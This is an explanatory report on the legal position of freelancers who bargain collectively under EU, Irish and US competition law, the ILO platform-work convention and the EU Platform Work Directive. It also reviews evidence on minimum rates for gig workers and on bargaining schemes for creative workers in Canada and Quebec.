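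## May freelancers legally bargain together?

Freelancers who agree on a minimum rate may be breaking the law. Competition law generally treats a self-employed illustrator as a business, so illustrators who agree to charge at least €300 a drawing may be forming an illegal cartel. European authorities and some American states have made exceptions, but these protect freelancers with one large client much better than those with many small ones.

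### Why competition law treats freelancers as businesses

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between "undertakings" that restrict competition, for example by fixing prices. An undertaking is anyone engaged in an economic activity, whatever their legal form. A translator who sells her services to clients and bears her own business risk is normally an undertaking, even if she has no staff and earns less than the minimum wage.

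Competition law makes an exception for employees. Without it, every wage agreement would be a price-fixing agreement among people who sell labour. In the 1999 case *Albany*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that agreements between employers' and workers' organisations to improve pay and conditions fall outside Article 101, because applying competition law would defeat their social purpose.

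### The Dutch orchestra case

In *FNV Kunsten Informatie en Media v Staat der Nederlanden* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how far this exception reaches. Dutch orchestras hire substitutes when their own musicians are absent, some as employees and others as freelancers. In 2006 and 2007, two unions and an association representing the orchestras agreed on minimum fees for both groups. Freelancers were to receive at least 16% more than employed substitutes for rehearsals and concerts.

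In December 2007, the Dutch competition authority announced its opinion that competition law applied to the freelancers' fees. In response, the employers' association ended the agreement and refused to sign another with minimum fees for freelancers, even though the authority had not fined anyone. The union FNV sued the Dutch state.

The Court held that freelance substitutes are in principle undertakings, even if they do the same work as employees. A union that negotiates for them therefore acts as an association of undertakings. But the *Albany* exception applies if they are "false self-employed", meaning their situation is comparable to that of employees. National courts must check whether they work under the client's direction, particularly on the time, place and content of the work, whether they share the client's commercial risks, and whether they form an integral part of its business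 during the job.

The appeal court in The Hague decided in 2015 that the substitutes met this test. An orchestra tells its musicians what to play, when and where. Few illustrators or translators take such detailed instructions, since they usually work at home and choose their own hours. The judgment helped the substitutes but left most commissioned workers without a clear right to bargain.

### The European Commission's guidelines

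The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) widened the exception. They apply to solo self-employed people who rely mainly on their own labour and negotiate with professional clients. The table lists the protected groups.

| Group | Condition | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Economically dependent freelancers | They earn on average at least 50% of their total work-related income from one client, over one or two years | Outside Article 101 |
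| Freelancers who work side by side with employees | They do the same or similar tasks for the same client, under its direction | Outside Article 101 |
| Platform workers | They negotiate with a digital labour platform that organises their work | Outside Article 101 |
| Freelancers who face a whole sector | The clients in the negotiation represent the whole sector or industry | The Commission will not intervene |
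| Freelancers who face a larger client | The client has an annual turnover or balance sheet total above €2 million, or at least 10 staff; clients that negotiate jointly can be counted together | The Commission will not intervene |
| Occupations protected by national law | Parliament has given them bargaining rights, or exempted them from national competition law, for social reasons | The Commission will not intervene |
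| Authors and performers | They bargain under national measures that implement the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, which excludes authors of computer programs from its rules on fair pay | The Commission will not intervene |

An agreement outside Article 101 is not a cartel under EU law. If the Commission only promises not to intervene, the agreement may still break the law, and the promise does not bind the courts. Even for the first three groups, the Commission relies on its own reading of past cases to place their agreements outside Article 101. The 50% threshold, for example, does not appear in the orchestra judgment, and the Court of Justice could interpret the treaty more narrowly.

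The guidelines also limit what freelancers can agree on. Agreements may cover pay, working time, insurance and notice, but they may not set the prices charged to consumers or limit a client's freedom to hire the workers it needs. Established illustrators therefore could not use an agreement to keep beginners out. Freelancers may coordinate their demands as far as the negotiation requires, but the guidelines do not protect a price that they fix among themselves without negotiating with clients, such as an unwritten minimum price for logos like the one Hasan's Bangladeshi interviewees described.

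The guidelines also do not require clients to negotiate. A publisher that refused to meet its illustrators before 2022 can still refuse, although it can less easily cite competition law as the reason.

Extending an agreement adds another legal risk, because the Court's case law bars governments from requiring or reinforcing an illegal cartel. A government could fairly safely extend an agreement that falls outside Article 101, but if the Commission merely tolerates the agreement, the extension might not survive a challenge from a client that never signed it. Setting fees by law instead is also risky. In 2019, the Court ruled that Germany's binding minimum fees for architects and engineers breached EU rules on services. Germany had defended the fees as a guarantee of quality, yet it let people without proven qualifications do the same planning work.

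### Three freelancers under the guidelines

Suppose an illustrator earns €30,000 a year, including €18,000 from one publisher. Because the publisher provides 60% of her income, she and its other dependent illustrators can bargain with it collectively. The publisher then starts using an image generator and halves its orders from her to €9,000. Her income falls to €21,000 and the publisher's share to 43%, below the 50% threshold, though the average over both years is still about 53%. If her orders stay at the lower level for another year, she will no longer count as economically dependent on the publisher, because it has replaced so much of her work with AI.

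A freelancer may not need that status to bargain collectively. The European Commission will not intervene against a collective agreement with a publisher that has at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million. Her country's copyright rules may also cover her as an author. The Commission's guidelines give the example of freelance journalists who negotiate a 20% pay increase with a newspaper and magazine publisher.

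A translator with thirty small clients is in a much weaker position. If each provides about 3% of her income, she depends on none of them. If each also has fewer than ten staff and a turnover of €500,000, she and her colleagues cannot rely on the size threshold when they negotiate with these clients one at a time. If five of the clients negotiate together, their combined turnover is €2.5 million and the threshold is met. But the clients have no obvious reason to form a group that would help translators demand more money.

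Translators could also show that bargaining power is unequal in another way, but they would have to argue this from the facts of their case. Those who translate books or films have better prospects, because copyright rules or national bargaining laws may cover them. The guidelines do not cover work for private individuals. If a translators' association instead tells its members to charge at least €0.12 a word, it risks an investigation for price-fixing.

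A designer who works through a platform may negotiate pay with it alongside other designers if the platform has a contract with her and plays a significant role in matching her with clients. A website that only displays designers' profiles does not count. The rule applies whatever the platform's size and however many clients the designers have.

The guidelines allow drivers and ride-hailing companies to agree on a minimum fee of €10 per ride for the driver, but do not protect an agreement among the companies to charge passengers at least €10. Pay is harder to separate from prices on a platform where freelancers bid for jobs, because when a client pays a designer's bid, the designer's fee and the client's price are almost the same. An agreement would be safer if it set what designers receive and left the platform free to decide its commission.

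### Ireland's named occupations

Irish law lists freelance occupations that may bargain collectively. *Freelance Workers to Regain Union Rights*, by the actors' union Irish Equity, compares the Dutch case with a 2004 decision in which Ireland's competition authority objected to agreed fees for self-employed voice-over actors. In 2017, the Irish parliament exempted voice-over actors, session musicians and freelance journalists from the competition rules against collective bargaining.

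A union can apply to the minister to add other occupations to the list. It must show that the workers are false self-employed or "fully dependent", meaning that they earn their main income from no more than two clients. The illustrator in the example could qualify, but the translator could not. The union must also show that the exemption would have little or no economic effect on the market. This is a strange condition for a law meant to help people raise their pay, since an agreement that raised fees substantially might fail it.

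The exemption gives the named occupations more certainty than a test of income or client size, because a journalist does not lose it when she finds a new client. But parliament or the minister has to anticipate which occupations need help. The 2017 list leaves out translators and illustrators, whose work generative AI can now partly replace.

### The United States: labour or a product?

American antitrust law has punished even poorly paid freelancers for acting together. In 1983, about 100 self-employed lawyers in Washington, DC, were defending poor people for as little as $20 an hour. They refused new cases until the city raised their pay, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that they had illegally fixed prices.

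Congress has exempted labour disputes from antitrust law since the early twentieth century. A workers' organisation may act in its own interest in a dispute over the terms of work, as long as it does not conspire with businesses. The 1932 Norris–LaGuardia Act applies even if the two sides are not employer and employee. The Supreme Court did not discuss this exemption in the lawyers' case.

The federal appeals court for the First Circuit applied antitrust law's labour exemption to contractors in *Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños* (2022). Jockeys in Puerto Rico received $20 for each race, plus a share of the prize money if they finished near the front. In 2016, 37 of them refused to ride for three days. A trial court treated this as an illegal boycott by independent businesses and ordered them and their association to pay more than $1 million.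 The appeals court reversed the decision because the jockeys were seeking higher pay for their labour, which the exemption covers whether or not they are employees.

Creative work is hard to classify as labour or a product. In 1942, the Supreme Court refused to apply the labour exemption to fishermen who sold their catch to a packing company, because the dispute was about the price of fish. A designer who charges by the hour resembles the jockeys, but an illustrator who licenses finished pictures may look more like the fishermen, even if each picture took her a week to draw.

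The jockeys' case also leaves doubt about whether a sector-wide agreement would be legal. The ruling protected a refusal to work, and it binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states. Once workers sign an agreement with their clients, they need a separate antitrust exemption. Judges developed that exemption from federal labour law, which excludes independent contractors. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, voted three to two for a policy statement that contractors may organise over pay. The statement doesn't bind courts or stop clients from suing, and later commissioners can withdraw it.

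### Bargaining under state supervision

A state can give contractors firmer protection by running the bargaining scheme itself. Federal antitrust law does not stop states from replacing competition with regulation. Private parties that fix prices under such a scheme are immune if the state has clearly adopted a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises the rates they set. A state official therefore has to review the agreed rates and be able to reject them.

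In 2015, Seattle passed an ordinance that let drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft choose a representative to bargain over pay. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued, and in 2018 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the scheme was not immune from antitrust law. Washington State had authorised cities to regulate taxis and similar services, but not to let drivers and companies fix the payments between them. The law also required the state, not the city, to supervise the bargaining.

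For a scheme to be valid under the judgment, a state legislature would have to explicitly authorise bargaining over freelancers' rates, and a state agency would have to approve each agreement. Massachusetts and California later built state supervision into their bargaining laws for ride-hailing drivers. A similar law for illustrators would need an agency able to judge whether a price per drawing is reasonable, and to reassess it when AI changes the market.

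American states have more freedom to create sector-wide bargaining for contractors than for employees. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs bargaining by most private-sector employees, and the Supreme Court has long prevented states from adding their own rules on matters that Congress regulated or deliberately left to employers and unions. A state therefore cannot force all private restaurants to negotiate jointly with a restaurant workers' union. It can still set minimum terms, and California empowered a council to do so for fast food.

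The federal act has excluded independent contractors since 1947, so states can give them bargaining rights. In the Seattle case, the appeals court rejected the claim that federal labour law blocked the ordinance. But if federal authorities decided that the workers were employees, the state scheme could become invalid, and the workers would come under a federal system that gives them no right to insist on sector-wide bargaining.

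### ILO Convention 193

The ILO adopted its convention on platform work on 12 June 2026, with 406 votes in favour, 8 against and 36 abstentions. Governments, employers and workers vote separately at the ILO. According to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the social and solidarity economy, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against, and 11 other governments abstained, including Germany, the United Kingdom and India.

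The ILO text recognises the right of platform workers of any status to bargain collectively. It also requires ratifying countries to ensure that these workers are paid in full and on time, with clear information about deductions. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems affect their work. If software makes a significant decision that harms their access to work, they can request a written explanation. They can also ask for a review if it blocks their pay or closes their account, although the phrase "as appropriate" leaves governments some discretion.

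The convention's largest omission for freelancers is a minimum rate. It requires governments only to consider extending minimum-wage measures to the self-employed, so a government could comply by considering the idea and rejecting it. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, regards this duty as a clear step forward. The convention also does not require governments to extend agreements to clients outside the platform.

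It also does little about displacement. Its rules on automated systems cover software that manages workers, for example by ranking them or assigning jobs. If a client stops hiring a copywriter because a chatbot writes the text, no automated system has made a decision about her account, so she has nothing to appeal.

Countries can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they face substantial problems in applying the convention. De Stefano notes that the negotiating record suggests simple job boards are outside its scope. For work across borders, the law of the country where the work is done generally applies under the convention. A designer in Manila who works for a client in Toronto would normally come under Philippine rules and could undercut a Canadian minimum rate.

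No ratifications had been reported by early December 2026. Unions in Mauritius met the labour minister in September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, published by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions. The convention takes effect 12 months after two countries register their ratifications, so it is unlikely to bind anyone before the end of 2027.

### The Platform Work Directive after its deadline

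EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, and unions warn that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). About ten more had finished consulting unions and employers or published work plans (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive.

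*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) points out that shortly before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft law. The Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. But a fine does little for platform workers, who generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform until their government passes a law.

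The directive presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed. Workers who become employees can bargain without worrying about competition law. The presumption will help delivery riders more than online designers who choose their own clients and prices, because those designers are more likely to be genuinely self-employed.

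The EU directive still gives freelancers who remain self-employed some rights, but it sets no minimum fee for them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists access to information about automated systems and human review of significant decisions. Platforms must also provide a private channel through which workers can contact one another, which could be especially useful to online freelancers who never meet.

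### Do consumers pay for freelancers' bargaining?

Competition authorities worry that if all translators demand the same minimum rate, clients cannot find a cheaper translator and will pass the cost on to consumers. Some books will cost more and others will go untranslated, whatever the agreement's purpose. Well-paid professionals, too, can describe a cartel as protection against powerful clients.

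Supporters of bargaining reply that freelancers who face a large client do not set prices in a competitive market, so a higher fee may only offset the client's buyer power. The European Commission relies on this argument when it presumes that a client with at least ten staff or more than €2 million in turnover has the stronger bargaining position.

That presumption is crude because a ten-person publisher has little power over an illustrator whom every rival wants to hire, and the guidelines set no upper limit on freelancers' incomes. In one example, the guidelines protect self-employed architects who earn 90% of their income from one firm. Bargaining power also differs between platforms. Freelancers on Mechanical Turk had far less than those Stanton and Thomas studied, but the guidelines treat both groups alike.

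But the effect on consumers is often small. Suppose a publisher pays €3,000 for the pictures in a children's book and sells 5,000 copies at €15. A 20% higher fee costs the publisher €600, or 12 cents a copy. Even if it passes on the whole amount, the price of the book rises by less than 1%. The effect would be larger for a private customer who orders a translation of a birth certificate, because the freelancer's fee is most of what the customer pays. European law does not protect collective agreements on the prices freelancers charge such customers.

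Generative AI further weakens the consumer objection. A cartel can raise prices only if its customers have no good alternative, and many clients can now use software instead. This strengthens the case for allowing freelancers to bargain, although it also makes a badly chosen rate more likely to lose them work. The objection still has force where AI is not good enough, as with contracts that need a specialised legal translator. In those cases, authorities could review the agreed rates, as American states must, instead of prohibiting the negotiations.

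## What happened when minimum rates were set for gig workers and other contractors?

Minimum rates have usually raised what contractors earn for an hour or a job. Their effect on monthly income has been less consistent, because when rates rise, clients may buy less work and more people may compete for it. The best evidence on online freelancing comes from a platform that randomly assigned clients different minimum rates. Most of the other evidence is about drivers and couriers, whose customers have fewer alternatives.

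### A randomised minimum for online freelancers

*Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (Horton, 2025) reports an experiment on a large platform where clients post jobs and freelancers bid an hourly rate. An earlier draft (Horton, 2017) describes the method in detail. The platform randomly assigned 159,656 new job openings to have either no minimum rate, as three-quarters did, or a minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. Freelancers who bid below the minimum had to raise their bid before the client could see it. Neither side knew about the experiment, so clients got the same applicants as usual, except that the lowest bidders asked for more.

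The median rate for administrative work such as data entry and web research was only about $4 an hour, so even these low minimums could matter. The table therefore shows separately the openings that Horton expected would pay less than $5 an hour. The figures for hours come from the online appendix to Horton (2025) and count an unfilled opening as zero hours.

| Outcome | All openings | Openings likely to pay under $5 |
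|---|---|---|
| Chance that the client hired anyone, $4 minimum | Down 2 percentage points, from 35% | Down 4 percentage points, from 38% |
| Hourly pay of those hired, $4 minimum | Up 15% | Up about 40% |
| Hours worked per opening, across the three minimums | Down 13–19% | Down 18–37% |

Most clients who would have hired someone still did, but for many fewer hours. A 15% higher rate offsets at most a 13% drop in hours, and hours fell by at least that much. Horton found no detectable increase in freelancers' earnings.

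Clients who had to pay more chose more productive freelancers, who finish a job sooner, and this may explain about half of the fall in hours. With a $4 minimum, the people who won low-paid jobs had previously earned about 15% more per hour than those who won such jobs without a minimum. Americans' share of these jobs rose from 7% to 10%, while Bangladeshis' share fell from 21% to 18%. Some of the higher pay therefore went to people other than those a minimum rate is supposed to help.

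Clients do not seem to have avoided the minimum. They did not post more fixed-price jobs, which were exempt, and Horton found no sign that they advertised the same jobs on a rival platform. However, all the main rivals also had minimum rates at the time. Clients might have left more readily for a platform without one.

### When the whole platform had a minimum

In 2014, after the experiment, the platform introduced a minimum of $3 an hour for all hourly jobs. It announced the change about two and a half months in advance, but clients did not rush to hire cheap freelancers before it took effect. Once it did, hired freelancers' hourly pay rose by 10 to 15% and hours per filled job fell by about 6%.

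This time, the chance that a client who posted a job would hire somebody did not fall, and may have risen. But that rate excludes any jobs that clients never posted because they expected to pay too much, and the published paper reports a large reduction in postings for the kind of work that would have paid less than the minimum. The experiment could not detect this response because each opening received its minimum only after the client had posted it.

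The lowest-paid freelancers, who had been bidding between $2 and $3, won about three jobs for every 200 applications before they raised their bids and about one afterward. They did not leave the platform or apply for fewer jobs, but Horton followed them for only two weeks.

*Workers Response to Price Uncompetitiveness*, by Filippas, Horton and van Inwegen, describes a companion experiment that followed workers instead of job openings. The platform set a minimum rate that individual freelancers could bid. Among those who had usually charged less than that minimum, the chance of finding a job fell by 30%, while pay for those who found one rose by 9%. The freelancers with a minimum earned less overall, searched less and were more likely to leave the platform. This is a harsher test than a sector-wide rate because their competitors could still undercut them.

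This happened years before ChatGPT. In 2014, a client who thought $3 an hour was too much for data entry could do the work themselves or leave it undone. The minimum mainly affected administrative jobs, many of which AI can now do. The fall in postings would probably be larger today, unless the most price-sensitive clients have already left.

### Seattle's minimum per delivery

Since 13 January 2024, Seattle has required delivery apps to pay drivers a minimum for each order. The first rates were $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, or $5 if that was higher. A 20-minute, three-mile delivery had to pay at least $11.02 before tips. The minimum covers the time from when the driver accepts the order until the delivery is complete, but not the wait for the next order.

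An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay*, compared drivers who had worked in Seattle before the law with drivers elsewhere in Washington State. Their data came from an app that many drivers use to track their earnings across platforms. For regular drivers in Seattle, base pay per delivery rose by $4.09 from an average of $4.87. Tips fell by $1.51, partly because Uber Eats and Instacart stopped letting customers tip when they placed an order. Including other payments, total earnings per delivery rose by $3.56 from $10.37, an increase of 34%.

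But these drivers also made 26% fewer deliveries a month. Since 1.34 × 0.74 is about 0.99, the two changes almost cancelled out. Monthly earnings rose in the first month and then returned to their old level. Drivers waited about five minutes longer between orders and drove further to reach the next one, and there was no clear sign that they worked fewer hours. Occasional drivers may have gained slightly, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

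Drivers lost orders partly because customers ordered less after several apps added a fee of about $5 in Seattle. They also faced more competition from new drivers. Within three months, drivers who had started after the law took effect were making most of the Seattle deliveries in the data. Elsewhere in the state, established drivers still made twice as many deliveries as newcomers.

An and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the average driver earns

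*E* = *pQ* / *N*,

where *p* is pay per delivery, *Q* is the total number of deliveries and *N* is the number of drivers who share them. If 100 drivers share 1,000 deliveries at $10 each, they earn $100 each. If a minimum raises pay to $13 and orders fall to 900, each driver earns $117. This attracts other people, and once 17 more drivers have joined, everyone is back to $100. In this model, a minimum per delivery raises drivers' earnings only if something limits the number of new drivers and orders fall by a smaller percentage than pay rises.

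The study ends in July 2024, and its sample may not be typical of all drivers. An and colleagues suspect that the apps made tipping harder partly to turn drivers against the law. If so, drivers might do better once the companies accept that the law is permanent.

The city has since published data on every driver who worked for the five largest companies. *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, 2026) finds that drivers earned an average of $30.12 for each hour spent on deliveries, before tips and after the cost of driving. When other expenses and the time between orders are included, they earned $15.98 for each hour online, or $19.98 with tips and bonuses. An outside estimate put pay before the law as low as $3.17 per hour online, but it used different data.

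Orders fell in the first weeks, then recovered. Weekly orders averaged 3.2% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. The number of driver accounts active in a typical week grew by 12.9%, so orders per account fell by about 9%, which fits An and colleagues' explanation. The delivery business survived the minimum rate. But the city's data start when the law took effect, so they cannot show whether established drivers were better off than before.

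### New York's minimum per hour

New York City began with ride-hailing, introducing a pay standard in February 2019 that was meant to give app drivers the equivalent of the city's $15 minimum wage after expenses. In *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard*, Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020) analysed 500 million trips and found that driver pay rose by about 9% in the first year. Fares rose slightly, but not much more than in Chicago, which had no pay standard.

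New York City's minimum for restaurant delivery took effect in December 2023 at $17.96 an hour before tips. Unlike Seattle, the city counts the time couriers spend waiting as well as the time they spend on deliveries when it checks whether an app has paid enough in total. An idle courier therefore costs the app money, which gives the company a reason to limit how many people can log on.

Average pay for New York City's app delivery workers, including tips, has risen from $10.48 to $27.32 an hour since December 2023, according to *Delivery apps tried to take away workers’ tips* (2026), published by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's minimum pay rule. Customers now place 3.3 million orders a week, 700,000 more than when the rule began. The department compares New York only with its own past, so orders might have grown even faster without the rule. Still,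 these figures are hard to reconcile with the fear that customers would stop ordering.

Much of the improvement came from less waiting. Economist James Parrott's *How New York Improved Worker Earnings* (Center for New York City Affairs) reports that the number of couriers fell from 76,000 in the last quarter before the rule to 70,000 in late 2025. Unpaid waiting fell by three-quarters for those who remained. An analysis by the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group whose members include Uber and DoorDash, found that couriers made 58% more deliveries per hour. Parrott, who also co-wrote the ride-hailing study, argues that Seattle's drivers gained less because the city's law did not limit entry by new drivers.

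Couriers who could not log on lost income as a result. Dendi Sherpa, a courier, told Streetsblog NYC (2024) that he had made about $600 a week before the rule and now made half that, because Uber Eats sometimes offered him no work for days. He and nearly 20 others protested at City Hall against these "lockouts". Uber Eats at one point reported a waiting list of more than 27,000 people. Average hourly pay leaves out couriers who get no work, so it overstates the benefit to couriers as a group.

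When the minimum took effect, Uber Eats and DoorDash also made it harder to tip by moving the option to a screen that customers saw only after delivery. Tips had provided about half of couriers' earnings before the rule, according to a city survey cited by Fortune (2024). DCWP's *Delivery Worker Tipping Report* shows that average tips on the two apps fell from $3.66 to $0.93 per delivery. Couriers lost more than $550 million in tips as a result, while tips on rival apps held steady (DCWP, 2026). Their total pay still rose by $1.2 billion.

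The city responded with a law that, since 26 January 2026, has required apps to offer a tip at or before checkout. Average tips rose from $1.18 to $2.29 per delivery within four weeks. Companies are likely to make similar adjustments wherever a rule covers only part of what a contractor receives. A publisher that has to pay a minimum fee per illustration could stop paying for revisions or ask for more rights to the picture.

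The two delivery rules are compared below.

| | New York | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| What the minimum covers | Hours, with waiting counted in the app's total | Minutes and miles on each delivery |
| New couriers | Apps limit access | Apps kept adding drivers |
| Waiting between orders | Down by three-quarters | Up by about five minutes |
| Tips | Fell sharply, then partly recovered after a new law | Fell by $1.51 per delivery for regular drivers |
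| Effect on pay | Hourly pay more than doubled for couriers with access | No lasting rise in regular drivers' monthly earnings |

The difference supports Benjaafar and colleagues' prediction that a floor on average pay, including waiting time, helps workers more than a floor on pay for only the time spent on jobs, but that kind of floor also requires somebody to decide who gets to work.

### Australia's truckers and platform workers

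Australia's first attempt at minimum rates for contractors lasted about two weeks. The Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal, which Parliament had created in 2012, ordered minimum payments for contractors who drove their own trucks on long-distance routes or made deliveries for supermarkets. The order's supporters argued that low rates pushed drivers to speed and to work while exhausted. After a short delay in court, the order took effect on 7 April 2016. On 18 April, Parliament voted to abolish the tribunal, and the order ended three days later.

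Many owner-drivers had campaigned against the order meant to protect them. They expected to lose clients to large haulage companies with employed drivers, which did not have to pay the new rates. Owner-drivers also often accepted a low price for a return load rather than drive home empty, and the order threatened to end this. The rates did not last long enough for anyone to measure their effects. Freelancers could likewise lose clients if a minimum rate applies to them but not to other suppliers of the same service, such as AI companies.

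Australia's second attempt is broader and more cautious. Since August 2024, the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, has been able to set minimum standards for "employee-like" workers on digital platforms. Eligibility depends on whether these contractors have little bargaining power, little control over their work or lower pay than comparable employees. The commission can set pay, but it cannot impose overtime rates or turn the workers into employees. Platforms and unions can also make voluntary collective agreements.

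In November 2025, the Transport Workers' Union, Uber Eats and DoorDash agreed that food delivery workers would be paid at least A$31.30 an hour from July 2026, if the commission approved it. In 2016, contractors learned of a rate that many of them did not want. A similar revolt is less likely this time because the two largest delivery companies helped negotiate the rate. The arrangement also resembles extension, because an order from the commission can bind platforms that did not take part in the talks.

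### French agreements for drivers and couriers

France has come closest to sector-wide bargaining for self-employed platform workers. Ride-hailing drivers and delivery couriers each elect organisations to negotiate for them with associations of platforms. ARPE, a public authority created in 2021, organises the elections. If it approves an agreement, the terms bind every platform in the sector, including those that did not sign.

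The drivers' first agreement, in January 2023, guaranteed them €7.65 per ride. A second agreement in December 2023 raised this to €9 and added minimums of €1 per kilometre and €30 per hour of driving for customers. The parties renegotiated within a year, fast enough to be useful in a market that AI is changing.

Couriers got a weaker agreement in April 2023, which several unions refused to sign. It guarantees €11.75 an hour, but only for the time between accepting an order and delivering it. If couriers spent 56.5% of their time online on deliveries, as drivers in Seattle did, they would be guaranteed about €6.60 per hour online, before the cost of a bicycle or scooter.

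Turnout in the elections was also low, at about 4% among drivers and 2% among couriers in 2022. Low turnout makes it easier for critics to say that the organisations do not speak for the workers, and gives the organisations little power to threaten a strike. The French scheme shows that a government can extend terms to self-employed people without a strong union, but extending weak terms does not improve them.

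### Driver bargaining in Massachusetts and California

The two American laws use signatures instead of elections to decide who can negotiate. Massachusetts voters approved their state's law in November 2024, and in May 2026 a union passed the 25% threshold for representing all drivers. If its talks with the companies fail, the law provides for mediation and arbitration, and the state's labour secretary must approve the result.

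California's governor signed a similar law in October 2025, covering more than 800,000 ride-hailing drivers. An organisation needs signatures from 10% of active drivers to qualify and 30% to become their bargaining representative. The state's Public Employment Relations Board supervises the process, and ride-hailing companies must supply data about their drivers. As part of a political deal, California also reduced the insurance that Uber and Lyft must carry against accidents caused by uninsured motorists, and the companies then dropped their opposition to the law.

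Both states already had minimum pay rules. Under a 2024 settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general, Uber and Lyft agreed to pay at least $32.50 for each hour drivers spend collecting and carrying passengers. California guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage for that time, plus a payment per mile. Bargaining could add pay for waiting, or rules on when a company may close a driver's account. The Massachusetts union has represented drivers for only a few months, so it is too early to judge from either law whether bargaining achieves more than these minimums.

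A similar law for freelancers would need a reliable list of the workers in a trade. Uber can count its active drivers, but no company has a list of all the illustrators in Massachusetts. Thresholds of 25 or 30% would be realistic for designers on a single large platform, but almost impossible to verify for people who find their clients by e-mail. Both laws also exclude delivery couriers, which suggests that legislators have defined the sector narrowly even for platform work.

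### Which results apply to online work?

Restaurant meals in Seattle have to be delivered by someone in or near the city, which limits how far orders can fall when delivery gets more expensive. Ride-hailing in New York is similar. According to An and colleagues, Koustas and his co-authors estimated that a 1% price increase reduces trips on a given route by 0.68%, so drivers as a group earn more when fares rise. Online clients in Stanton and Thomas's data were about five times as sensitive to price. The growth in New York's food orders is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to translation orders.

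Clients in Horton's study gave up on hiring much less often than Stanton and Thomas's estimates would suggest. One likely reason is that the minimum raised only the lowest bids, so clients could still hire another applicant at an unchanged price. A low minimum may therefore do little harm to freelancers as a group, though it shifts work away from beginners and people in poorer countries. A minimum near the typical rate would raise most bids and leave clients fewer ways to avoid paying more.

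The platform's minimum also applied to freelancers everywhere, so work moved from Bangladesh to the United States. A minimum for Canadians alone could easily push work out of Canada, because designers in Manila could undercut it. On this evidence, an agreement with a platform covering all its freelancers would protect Canadian designers better than such a rule, as long as clients do not move to another platform.

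Seattle's problem with newcomers is likely to be worse online, because anybody with a computer can bid for a writing job, while a delivery driver needs a car and has to live nearby. New York's solution works because the company has to pay workers for waiting and controls who can log on to its app. A freelance platform could limit the number of bidders too, but this would shut out even more beginners and wouldn't help freelancers who work outside platforms.

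None of these schemes tested what happens when the client can replace the worker with software. A chatbot cannot deliver meals, and the clients in Horton's experiment did not have chatbots. A platform could test this by repeating the experiment today and asking clients who do not hire anyone how they got the work done. It would have to tell clients about the minimum before they post a job, or it would miss those who use AI instead of posting one.

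## How have bargaining schemes for self-employed creative workers performed?

Several countries let self-employed writers, artists and journalists bargain collectively, but there is little evidence that this has raised their pay. Quebec's writers gained the right to negotiate minimum terms with publishers in 2022 but had no agreement four years later. German literary translators agreed rates with some publishers in 2014, but few contracts pay those rates in full. Creative workers have generally reached agreements more easily with a few large institutions than with a whole industry.

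### Canada's federal scheme

Canada's Status of the Artist Act of 1992 gives independent contractors in the arts a bargaining system similar to the one for employees. A public body defines a sector, such as visual art, and certifies one association to represent all the self-employed artists in it. Only that association may then negotiate "scale agreements" with clients, which the act calls "producers" (Government of Canada, 2009). A scale agreement sets the minimum terms on which a producer can hire an artist or commission a work. It covers every artist in the sector who works for that producer, including those who never joined the association.

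Producers can form their own association to negotiate. The act, as published by Justice Canada, requires such an association to file a list of its members, keep it up to date and send it to the artists' association it is bargaining with. The artists therefore know which clients an agreement will bind, whereas freelancers in most other markets have no such list.

The scheme's main weakness is that it applies only to clients under federal authority. The Government of Canada lists these clients as broadcasters, federal departments, and most federal agencies and state-owned companies, including Canada Post and the National Gallery. An illustrator could use a scale agreement for a stamp design but not for a private publisher's cover.

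In 2014, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that artists' associations could also negotiate minimum fees for the use of existing works. The National Gallery had refused to bargain over these fees. The ruling helps illustrators who license finished pictures. Their position under American antitrust law is much less certain. There is no good estimate of how scale agreements have affected artists' pay or the number of commissions.

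### Quebec's writers and publishers

Most Canadian publishers come under provincial law. Until 2022, Quebec had one law for artists hired to work on a production, such as actors, and a weaker one for writers and visual artists. Under the weaker law, publishers could agree on mandatory contract terms with the writers' union, UNEQ, but they did not have to. UNEQ (2021) told legislators that it had sought such an agreement since 1988 without success.

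A reform in June 2022 brought both groups under one law. UNEQ now represents all professional writers of novels, poetry, essays and similar works, and the translators of those works. It can negotiate minimum pay, and no writer covered by an agreement may accept less. The law also requires agreements to include some payment for every kind of work or use they cover.

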